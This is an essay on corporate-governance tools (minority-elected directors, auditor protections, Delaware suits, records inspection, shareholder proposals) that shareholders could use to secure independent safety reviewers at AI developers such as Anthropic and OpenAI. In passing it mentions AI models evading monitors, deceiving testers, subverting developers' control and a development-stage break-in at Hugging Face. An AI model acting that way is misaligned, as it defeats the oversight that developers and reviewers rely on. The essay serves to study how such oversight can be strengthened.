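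A new external director needs a majority of all the votes and a majority of the votes cast by shareholders without ties to the controller. But if those shareholders cast no more than 2% of the company's total votes against the candidate, the controller's support is enough. For example, suppose a controller with 60% of the votes backs a candidate, and minority shareholders cast 1.1% of the total for the candidate and 1.9% against. The candidate joins the board despite losing among the minority.

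Re-election gives the minority more power. A shareholder with 1% of the votes can propose a sitting external director for another term, and the minority can approve it against the controller's wishes. A first-term director who expects to quarrel with the controller can therefore seek re-election with the minority's support.

All external directors must also sit on the audit committee, and one of them must chair it. The controller therefore can't keep them off that committee, whereas under cumulative voting the majority-elected directors could leave a minority director off it.

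#### Britain

Britain gives minority shareholders a temporary veto over independent directors. The FCA's *UKLR 6.2 Requirements with continuing application*, part of the financial regulator's listing rules, covers companies that are listed in the main category for commercial companies and have a controlling shareholder, generally someone with at least 30% of the votes. Both the shareholders as a whole and the independent shareholders (those other than the controller) must approve each independent director.

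If either group refuses, the company can propose the same person again. The second vote must take place 90 to 120 days after the first and needs approval only from the shareholders as a whole. Mondaq's *New dual process for appointing independent directors* describes the wait as a cooling-off period in which the two sides can talk.

In September 2016, a majority of the independent votes at Sports Direct, a sportswear retailer, went against its chairman, Keith Hellawell. Independent shareholders opposed him again in January 2017, but this time the founder, Mike Ashley, who owned about 55% of the company, had enough votes to re-elect Hellawell, who stayed until September 2018. The rule didn't prevent Ashley from overriding the other shareholders, but it forced him to do so in public.

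#### South Korea

South Korea limits the controlling shareholder's votes instead of counting the minority's separately. When shareholders elect audit committee members, nobody can vote more than 3% of the company's shares. The largest shareholder could previously get around this limit for independent candidates because relatives and related companies each had their own 3% cap. Since July 2026, the largest shareholder and these related parties have had to share a single cap, according to Sodali's *Korea implements Commercial Code reform initiating governance updates*.

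Suppose a founder owns 30% of a company and four related companies own 5% each. Other investors own the remaining half in small stakes, and those who vote hold 30% of the company. Under the old rule, the founder's group could cast votes worth 15% of the company, or a third of the votes counted. Under the new one, it can cast only 3%, or an eleventh. The cap also applies to votes on removing a committee member, as Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) explains, so the founder can't simply undo the election afterwards.

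Since 10 September 2026, large listed companies in South Korea have had to elect two audit-committee members separately from the other directors, instead of one. Invest Korea (2025) puts the threshold at 2 trillion won in assets (very roughly $1.4 billion), though smaller companies that choose to have an audit committee can also fall under the rule. Without separate election, a controlling shareholder could fill the board first, leaving shareholders to pick the committee from the controller's candidates.

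From the same date, those large companies can no longer use their articles to exclude cumulative voting. Sodali's *The Illusion of Cumulative Voting in South Korea* notes that a company still doesn't have to use it unless qualified shareholders ask. Most companies will first face the new rules at their 2027 annual meetings, so there is almost no evidence yet of how well they work. Asia Business Daily's *Second Amendment to the Commercial Act* reports that more directors nominated by minority shareholders are expected to join boards, with activist funds and the national pension service often deciding the result.

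### What minority shareholders do with their votes

Investors don't always use a right like this. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a 2013 study that found minority slates in only 40% of Italian board elections. If nobody submits one, the reserved seat goes to the controller's slate. Use has grown since, and Diligent reports that 56.1% of Italian listed companies had at least one minority-appointed director in 2021. Italy's association of fund managers helps by organising joint slates, so no single fund has to find the candidates and do the other work alone.

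The Israeli evidence is less encouraging. Hamdani and Yafeh (2012), in *Institutional Investors as Minority Shareholders*, found that Israeli institutions didn't vote on directors even where the law let them veto the controller's candidates. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that the right can deter a controller even if it goes unused for years, because the controller knows that investors may start using it after a scandal. That is plausible, but the deterrent is probably weak if nobody has seen investors use the right.

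American shareholders can look just as passive. In *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) consider the objection that Tesla's public investors raised no significant opposition to the directors who had approved Elon Musk's disputed pay package. They answer that those votes did not affect how courts would treat Musk's deals, and that investors would take more care if their votes did. But the Israeli institutions were passive even with a veto, so giving shareholders more power doesn't guarantee that they will take more care.

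#### Do these directors behave differently?

The most direct evidence comes from Italy. *Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) linked the list-voting system to open disagreement in the boardroom. *Independent Minority Directors and Firm Value in a Principal–Principal Agency Setting* (Moscariello and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian listed companies with more independent directors from minority slates tended to have higher market values. The directors may have improved those companies, but fund managers may also be more willing to nominate directors at companies they already think well of, which would produce the same pattern.

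Research on American directors who hold large stakes, or have ties to an investor who does, supports the same conclusion. Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer (2010), in *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors*, looked for executives who had received share options on suspiciously favourable dates. They found fewer such cases at companies where an independent pay committee included a large outside shareholder. However, most large American companies have no controlling shareholder, so these directors seldom had to defy someone who could remove them.

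All of this research measures what shareholders care about, such as pay, dissent and share prices. A director who protects investors' money well may have no interest in whether a model deceives its testers. In 2006, for example, the investors Carl Icahn and Warren Lichtenstein used cumulative voting to win Lichtenstein a seat on the board of KT&G, a South Korean tobacco company. They wanted the company to sell assets and return more cash to shareholders.

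#### Would they get in the way?

Controllers also object to minority-elected directors because a founder may have a plan that outsiders don't understand, and because a board that argues about everything may run the company badly. To address the first problem, Bebchuk and Hamdani would limit these directors' role to conflicts of interest. Similarly, Pacces, in *Controlling the corporate controller's misbehaviour*, would let the minority select only a few independent directors, whose job is to check deals between the company and its controller. On the second problem, Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that harmony isn't worth much when the controller and the other shareholders want different things.

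An investor could also attempt blackmail by nominating a troublemaker and offering to withdraw the nomination in return for a favour. A vote among all outside shareholders makes this difficult, because most of them would lose money if the troublemaker harmed the company.

### Auditors and the courts

EU law protects the auditor more directly. Article 38 of Directive 2006/43 requires member states to ensure that a company can dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a difference of opinion about accounting or audit procedures. If an auditor leaves before the end of its term, the company and the auditor must both explain why to the public authority that oversees auditors.

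A 2014 amendment also gave minorities a way to remove an auditor who is too close to the company. At listed companies, banks and insurers, the regulator or shareholders with at least 5% of the votes or capital can ask a court to dismiss the auditor, again on proper grounds. Requiring proper grounds makes it harder for the company to remove a strict auditor, and the right to go to court can help prevent the controlling shareholder from keeping a compromised one.

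Article 38 restricts dismissing an auditor but not letting the auditor's term expire, which is how a developer would most likely part with a reviewer. Its 5% threshold is also very high for a large company, requiring $50 billion of shares at one worth $1 trillion. Germany sets a fixed amount as an alternative to a percentage, so shareholders with stock worth €500,000 can ask a court to replace a newly elected auditor who appears biased.

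#### Germany's special auditor

German shareholders can also ask for a special auditor, who investigates a particular event instead of checking the annual accounts. The shareholders' meeting can appoint one by simple majority. If it refuses, section 142 of the Stock Corporation Act lets holders of 1% of the share capital, or of shares with a nominal value of €100,000, ask a court to appoint one. They must generally have owned the shares for at least three months before the meeting.

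The court appoints the special auditor if the facts justify a suspicion of dishonesty or of a gross breach of the law or the company's articles, normally one that occurred within the past five years. Management must open the company's books and answer the auditor's questions. The company pays for the audit, and the report is filed in the public commercial register, though a court can let the company leave out some sensitive facts. So an applicant with no board seat and almost no chance of winning a vote can obtain an investigation by someone neither management nor the controlling shareholder picked.

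Minority shareholders can wait years for a special audit, even after a court orders one. In 2017 a court in Celle appointed a special auditor to examine how Volkswagen's management had handled the diesel emissions scandal, after the company's dominant shareholders had voted against the idea. Volkswagen challenged the appointment in the Constitutional Court, which sent the case back in 2022, and by then the shareholders who had won in 2017 still had no report.

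The test is also too demanding for routine safety work. A court might well appoint an investigator if a developer appeared to have hidden a serious breakout from the authorities, but it would have no reason to appoint one merely because a developer gave its reviewer four days instead of 20.

### What an AI developer's charter could copy

None of these rules binds a Delaware company listed in New York, so a developer would have to adopt one voluntarily. The Israeli arrangement looks the most suitable for a director on the safety committee. The founders would have a say in the first appointment, when their worries about security and competence are most legitimate, but couldn't end the director's service for backing a strict reviewer. The charter would need to leave out Israel's 2% exception, which would often let the founders decide alone.

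A charter would also have to guarantee the director a seat on the safety committee. Italy and Israel both assign particular work to the position, and a charter could do the same by requiring the safety committee's chair to be a director approved by minority shareholders.

Part of this has an American precedent. In 1976 the American Stock Exchange began to admit companies with two classes of shares if the class with fewer votes could elect at least a quarter of the board. The rule lapsed in the 1980s, but Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a count of 26 companies that still had such an arrangement in 2012. One was The New York Times Company, where a family keeps control partly to protect the newspaper's independence. Delaware law generally prevents shareholders outside a class from removing that class's director without cause. Anthropic already uses the same method to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust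 choose directors.

Anthropic's charter could require the director in one of the three seats that the founders now control to also win the approval of outside Class A shareholders. A Korean-style cap on votes would have a similar effect. It would cut the founders' votes from 61.3% to 3%, against about 38.7% for everyone else if no outside holder exceeded the cap. But holding a separate vote without the founders' shares would be simpler than writing rules about which shareholders are related.

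The British version would be the easiest for founders to accept but the least useful for a reviewer. A founder willing to accept some bad publicity can wait ninety days to install a preferred committee member, even though that is about twice as long as Transluce's whole pilot at OpenAI.

#### Whose interests would the director protect?

Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument fits self-dealing better than safety. They are inclined not to have their proposed directors monitor financial disclosure, because they don't think controllers and other shareholders usually want different things from it. The same could be true of safety reviews, since a delay costs both the founder and other shareholders money, and many victims of a disaster would own no shares.

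Minority approval would help most when a founder has a personal reason to avoid scrutiny, such as a decision that a review might expose as reckless. In other cases, it would make the director independent of the founder but wouldn't give the director any particular reason to care about safety. A charter could partly address this by requiring candidates to have relevant expertise and no large holding in the company, but shareholders would still choose among the qualified candidates.

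#### A clause for the reviewer

Having shareholders vote on each decision about a reviewer would make little sense. Bebchuk and Kastiel warn that investors often lack the information to judge individual corporate decisions. A safety contract full of confidential details would be especially hard for shareholders to judge. Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest that investors approve a director to judge such decisions for them.

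A version of Article 38 would help the reviewer more, because a rule against unjustified dismissal works even if the shareholders don't care about safety. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, wrote such a rule into its charter and its contract with Larch. Larch would serve one four-year term, with no renewal. Northgate could end the contract early only on proper grounds, such as a leak or serious incompetence, and a disagreement about Larch's methods or findings wouldn't qualify. An arbitrator both sides had accepted in advance would decide any dispute, and Larch would keep its access in the meantime unless the arbitrator found an urgent security risk.

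Northgate's founder would still have a large say in choosing Larch at the start. A safety committee chaired by a director whom minority shareholders had approved could make that choice instead. The committee could also decide which models Larch may examine, so that Northgate's managers couldn't narrow its review without breaching the contract.

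## What can minority shareholders do without a board seat?

Northgate's founder would have to agree to a clause like that, and many founders would refuse. Outside shareholders can still use contracts, lawsuits, the right to inspect records and shareholder proposals, or they can sell their shares. Only contracts and lawsuits have a realistic chance of changing who reviews a developer's models. Inspection can uncover some documents, while shareholder proposals and selling mostly put pressure on the developer.

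### Contracts with large investors

An investor who puts in billions of dollars can negotiate rights that other shareholders don't have, and the developer must honour them even if its founders change their minds. People who buy shares through a broker can't negotiate such rights.

Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, has come closest to using this position for safety review. By 2023 the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of capability. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed it. Microsoft had skipped a review process it took part in, probably because it wanted the model in its own products.

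When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Microsoft that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on that claim. The panel wasn't set up to judge safety, but a developer that accepts an outside verdict on a technical question with an investor's money at stake could also accept one on safety.

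Google and Amazon seem to have obtained less at Anthropic. According to court documents that became public in 2025, Google owned 14% of the company but had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Google's and Amazon's Class N shares in the listed company normally carry no vote either.

Some minority shareholders also sell Anthropic cloud computing. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Suppliers of that size can surely reach Anthropic's executives, but no published account mentions a right to approve, question or replace a safety reviewer. It also isn't clear that outsiders should want Google or Amazon to have that right, since both profit when Anthropic grows and both sell their own AI models.

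### Suing the directors

#### Failure of oversight

Delaware courts can hold directors liable for poor oversight if they made no real effort to set up a system that would bring serious risks to their attention, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. The test goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company. A shareholder brings the claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company.

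Most of these suits fail early because the plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Two of the best-known suits that were allowed to proceed concerned safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. In 2021 a judge allowed a suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. The two sides then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The shareholders also changed the board without winning an election, because Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

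Anthropic and OpenAI both have board committees on safety, which would make it hard to argue that they have no system for overseeing it. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the directors had ignored a warning, such as one in an outside reviewer's report. If METR told a committee that a model could evade its monitors, the committee took no action, and the model later caused serious damage, the minutes would be strong evidence against the directors. A board might try to avoid such warnings by choosing reviewers with a narrow scope, but if it did so to avoid hearing about serious risks, shareholders could claim that it had no oversight system.

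Courts have also been more willing to hear these claims when the company broke a law than when it took a bad business risk, so the new duties in Illinois and elsewhere should help plaintiffs a little. But the suit usually comes after the harm, and it can change a reviewer only through a settlement or by scaring the board into acting.

Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for an oversight suit. Since 2025, Texas, the legal home of xAI's owner SpaceX, has let listed companies set a minimum of up to 3% of the shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

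#### The public-benefit suit

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations, so their shareholders can bring one more kind of claim. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance profit against other interests, and section 367 lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2%.

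At Anthropic the dollar figure is much the easier to reach. Its shares opened at a price that valued the company at $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), so 2% would have cost about $40 billion. At the $83 offer price, $2 million bought

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

The court values the shares as of the day the suit begins, so at $75 a share the plaintiffs would need nearly 26,700 shares. Small investors can pool their shares, and because the threshold is based on shares rather than votes, Google and Amazon could use their Class N shares too. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%.

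Bringing a suit is easier than winning it. Under section 365, directors have met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and wasn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a plaintiff couldn't win just by pointing to an Anthropic founder's $20 billion stake.

A plaintiff would therefore mostly have to challenge how the board reached its decision. Suppose Northgate were a public benefit corporation, and its board ended Larch's review after a ten-minute discussion, without opening Larch's report. A court might well find that the decision wasn't informed. If the directors had read the report and questioned both sides before ending the review, the suit would almost certainly fail.

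The Code doesn't list what a court may order. Delaware's Court of Chancery has broad powers to require or forbid actions, so it could perhaps suspend Larch's dismissal until the directors had considered it properly. It would be very unlikely to pick a reviewer itself. Damages are also improbable, because most charters protect directors from paying them for carelessness, and section 365 doesn't treat a failure to balance interests as a more serious breach unless the director had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise.

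No plaintiff appears to have won a suit of this kind. Plaintiffs have had few chances, since the listed public benefit corporations before Anthropic were far smaller. Among these companies, Boston 25 News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems.

The suit has two limits as a safety tool. People harmed by a model can't bring it, because directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. A shareholder could also sue for the opposite reason, claiming that the board neglected investors by delaying a profitable model to satisfy a reviewer. The lenient test would protect a careful board in that case too.

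Still, shareholders in ordinary companies can do less. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider the harm the company's conduct did to its shareholders' other investments. The pension fund has the same worry about AI. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors must pursue the value of their own company's shares.

#### Founder control and misleading statements

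Some suits challenge founder control. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, are being sued in the Court of Chancery for trying to secure control seven years after listing. Another suit challenges a change to Meta's share structure meant to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. If that suit succeeds, his majority could shrink over time, and other shareholders would gain some influence over the directors. Anthropic's founders would be harder to challenge, because they created their special share before the public bought any stock and described it in the prospectus.

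Investors can also sue under federal securities law if a developer misdescribes its outside reviews, for instance by calling a reviewer independent while hiding a large payment. The threat of a suit encourages accurate disclosure, but winning one gets the investor money and doesn't remove the reviewer. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so people who buy shares would have trouble claiming they weren't warned that models may misbehave.

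In September 2025 the SEC announced that a clause sending these claims to arbitration would no longer delay a company's listing, as Mondaq's *IPO Claims Moving From Courtroom To Conference Room?* explains. Arbitration is usually private, so the public would learn less from a dispute about a reviewer. But many lawyers think a 2025 change in Delaware law bars companies incorporated there from using such clauses.

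### Inspecting the company's records

A shareholder needs evidence before suing. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder, even the owner of a single share, inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Plaintiffs in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases used board records obtained this way to show what the directors had failed to discuss.

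Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. The law now specifies the core documents a company must produce, according to Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), two Delaware lawyers, one of whom helped draft the changes. The list in the Delaware Code includes minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors in connection with actions they took, and questionnaires about directors' independence. It leaves out emails, most commercial contracts and management's own files.

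A shareholder could probably see the minutes and the papers given to Northgate's safety committee if the committee voted to dismiss Larch, but there might be no minutes if managers let the contract expire.

The list covers papers connected with "actions taken" by the board or a committee. If the committee received Larch's report and did nothing, Northgate could argue that the report isn't on the list, even though that is when a shareholder would most want to see it. A court might reject that argument, but the shareholder would have to pay for the litigation.

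The shareholder must also act in good faith and describe the purpose and the documents wanted. The documents must relate specifically to that purpose. Northgate could black out unrelated passages and set reasonable limits on sharing the rest. If it refused, or didn't answer within five business days, the shareholder could go to the Court of Chancery.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that the court can order records beyond the list in only two circumstances. If the company has no minutes or other basic records, the court may order the nearest equivalent. Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. Inspection can force the company to disclose records to one shareholder, who may have to keep them confidential, but it does not change the reviewer's position.

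Public benefit corporations must also send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well they have promoted their public benefit. It must include objectives, standards and facts, but the directors choose the objectives and standards, so Anthropic could write one that barely mentions outside reviewers.

Section 366 of the Delaware Code allows a company's charter or bylaws to require periodic third-party certification that covers its public benefit. Such a bylaw would make one kind of outside reviewer compulsory. Shareholders in Delaware companies can normally amend the bylaws themselves, and the result binds the board. This would be harder for outside shareholders at Anthropic, because the founders' 50.1% extends to shareholder proposals generally, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Section 366 doesn't specify who would pick the certifier, so the board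 presumably would.

### Shareholder proposals

The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to include eligible shareholder proposals in its voting materials. A shareholder qualifies by holding at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Most proposals are requests that the board may decline even when a majority supports them.

Many individual investors could afford $25,000 of Anthropic stock, which was about 300 shares at the offer price. But someone who first bought at the listing on 19 November 2026 can't meet even the one-year test until November 2027, so new public investors probably won't be able to submit proposals for the company's first annual meeting. OpenAI's shareholders can't use the shareholder proposal rule while the company stays private.

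#### What companies can leave out

A company may exclude shareholder proposals that concern its ordinary business, including those that would micromanage it. Anthropic could probably exclude a proposal that it hire METR for three years. It would have a weaker case for excluding one that asks the board to report how it chooses, pays and removes its reviewers.

Companies used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that they could leave a shareholder proposal out of the proxy statement. In February 2025 the staff withdrew guidance that had favoured proposals on broad social issues, and that November it said it would stop giving its view on nearly all requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season. It would still reply that it didn't object if a company's lawyers vouched for the company's reasons.

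Amazon soon used the new procedure. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Resolution Rejections*, counted at least seven proposals that Amazon planned to exclude from its 2026 meeting, on subjects including AI. In its letters, the SEC relied solely on the word of Amazon's lawyers. The number of proposals put to Amazon shareholders had already fallen from 18 in 2023 to eight in 2025, before the SEC stepped back. Shareholders can still sue over an excluded proposal, but few will pay lawyers to force a vote that the board may disregard.

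In October 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, argued that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to make advisory proposals. If courts agreed, Delaware companies could exclude most of them.

Texas already allows much tighter limits. A 2025 law lets qualifying listed companies require anyone making a shareholder proposal to own $1 million of shares or 3% of the voting stock for six months, and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Elon Musk has about 79% of the votes at SpaceX on the 2025 figures, so a shareholder there couldn't reach 67% without soliciting him.

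#### How AI proposals have done

A controller's votes can hide strong support among everyone else. Let *s* be the part of all votes cast for a proposal and *c* the controller's part of the vote. If the controller votes against it, support among the other shareholders is

*s*/(1 − *c*).

In 2023 and 2024, Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for similar reports on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. The table also includes a 2024 proposal for a board committee on AI at Amazon and a 2026 proposal for a responsible AI policy at Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops. The table's figures are rounded.

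| Company | Request | Total support | Controller's votes | Support among others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on misinformation | 21% | No controller | 21% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on misinformation | 18% | 51% | 18 ÷ 49 = 37% |
| Meta, 2024 | Report on misinformation | 17% | 61% | 17 ÷ 39 = 44% |
| Amazon, 2024 | Board committee on AI | 10% | No controller | 10% |
| Shopify, 2026 | Responsible AI policy | 14% | About 48%, implied | 27% |

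The estimates for Alphabet and Meta are probably a little low, because some outside shareholders don't vote, which makes the controller's share of the votes cast larger. For Shopify, BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that 86.14% voted against, and that the group behind the proposal estimated 26.7% support among independent shareholders. Together these figures imply that insiders cast about 48% of the votes.

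Of the three votes on misinformation, Meta's appears to have had the least support overall, but it probably had the most among shareholders who were free to choose how to vote. The 44% doesn't prove that so many of them wanted the report, because investors may find it easier to protest when they know the proposal can't pass.

None of these proposals concerned who reviews a developer's models. Amazon's came nearest, since a committee on AI could have hired reviewers, but it received the least support. More recent campaigns have mostly been about other subjects. SOC Investment Group (2026) has asked Amazon to report what it earns on its investments in data centres, its own models and AI laboratories. The group has filed similar proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Oracle (SOC Investment Group, *Artificial Intelligence*). In June 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain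 how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). That request does concern oversight, but of Google's customers rather than its models.

Shareholders can also propose cumulative voting, but such proposals have had little support. Manifest's *Disney Defeat* (2026) reports that one at Disney in 2026 won 2.9% of the vote, and describes the idea as out of line with accepted good governance. Unlike Meta, Disney has no controlling shareholder, so its shareholders had less need of a reserved seat.

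At Anthropic, a proposal that every outside shareholder supported would still lose by about 61% to 39%. Resubmitting it would also be difficult. The SEC lets a company exclude a repeated proposal if it recently won less than 5% on a first vote, 15% on a second or 25% on a third. Those percentages include the controller's votes, so even with full turnout, a proposal at Anthropic would need 13%, 39% and then 65% of the outside votes to remain eligible for resubmission.

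Companies sometimes make concessions to get a proposal withdrawn. BetaKit describes a campaign by MÉDAC, a Québec investor group, to have 14 Canadian companies sign a government code on AI. Shareholders voted the proposal down at nine of them, and MÉDAC withdrew it after talks at others, including the Power Corporation of Canada. But the article concludes that few AI proposals have led to meaningful action.

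### Votes on the auditor

Shareholder votes to ratify a financial auditor apply even less pressure than most proposals. They are advisory because American law gives the appointment to the audit committee. The committee can keep an auditor that shareholders reject, though most committees would at least reconsider.

No developer appears to offer a similar vote on its safety reviewers. The law requires companies to have a financial auditor, a single firm hired for a full year and named in the voting materials, so adding a vote on it to the ballot is easy. A developer may use five reviewers in a year, some for six weeks, and no American law yet requires it to have any. From 2028, a developer's yearly audit in Illinois will involve one named firm, which would suit a vote much better. The developer could then ask its shareholders to approve that firm, and could publish the result without the founders'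 votes. The vote would still be only advisory, and the advice might be poor, since shareholders who want faster releases could vote against a strict auditor.

### Selling the shares

Shareholders who dislike how a company is run can sell their shares. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which, if no one controls the company, attracts buyers who may replace the management. Nobody can take over Anthropic that way, because the founders keep 50.1% of the general vote whoever owns the other shares.

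Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price within days of the listing. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* puts the company's cash at around $250 billion and cites a Financial Times analysis suggesting that a weak share price may not change management's priorities much. Anthropic doesn't need to please the market this month, but it may need to later. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Revenue may cover much of that, but if Anthropic has to sell more shares, large buyers could ask for better terms on outside review before investing. Employees also hold a lot of stock, and some will watch the price closely.

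Selling shares is an unclear way to object to a weak reviewer. A fund that sells Anthropic shares might be worried about reviewers, losses, interest rates or competition from OpenAI, and the share price wouldn't show which. The buyer may also care less about safety than the seller did. If Google or Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally gain votes. That could dilute the votes from the founders' own Class A shares, but couldn't give outsiders more than 49.9% of the vote.

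Investors who hold on to their shares can at least keep asking the company questions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that listed companies answer investors' questions partly to build trust, so he expects a lot more information from Anthropic. A shareholder who sells everything also loses the right to inspect records, file a proposal or sue on the company's behalf.

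## How much can reviewers, directors and shareholders find out?

Even shareholders who use all their rights need to know what to object to. Outside reviewers see part of what happens inside an AI developer, directors hear part of what managers and reviewers know, and everyone else gets what remains after redaction. Under the terms of one OpenAI pilot, a board committee would receive a serious finding about an unreleased model in full, but shareholders might never learn of it.

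### Between the developer and the reviewer

A reviewer who tests only finished models misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors every use. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was trying to become an embedded assessor when it published the paper, but the break-in is a fair example of what tests on finished models can miss.

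OpenAI's assessors will see much more than a finished model. UA.News reports that Apollo will get relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning results, including the model's rewards and any available record of its reasoning. It can also query checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. METR can sample checkpoints from one large training run and read what OpenAI's monitors flagged in it. Transluce will read models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its systems are safe.

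The terms tie this access to particular questions. Apollo, for instance, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement. They include the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Agreed claims give both sides something definite to check, but a reviewer who works through a list is less likely to find problems outside it.

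OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, a reason outsiders will find hard to assess. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. For example, competitors would like to copy the method a company uses to train a model to reason, but that method may also determine whether anyone can still detect the model's plans by reading its reasoning.

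Reviewers can also miss things in the material they do receive. During the Hugging Face investigation, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the third and last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps and pointed them out, according to Reuters. AI agents did much of the analysis, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), so it can't solve this by sending more people.

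#### Talking to employees

An employee can tell a reviewer which of a company's many documents to read. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that interviews "help you find your blind spots". At OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only with staff the company has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rule would probably deter an engineer from complaining to Apollo about her own manager.

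Apollo also can't publish information based on its talks with employees unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that it is true. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a log that shows the gap. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the system was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

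Such a rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken, and a published error about a company this size would spread widely. But an employee's account is most valuable when no record exists, and in that case it can be published only if OpenAI attests to it. Asking for attestation may also expose the source. If only three approved engineers knew about the weekend, management will have few people to suspect.

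#### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

The three say that the company's reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to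 outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had needed the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the employees' public letter. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published its evidence,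 and METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, if Korbak gave METR something useful that company policy barred him from sharing. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. So far it has not, and in November it signed METR as an embedded assessor.

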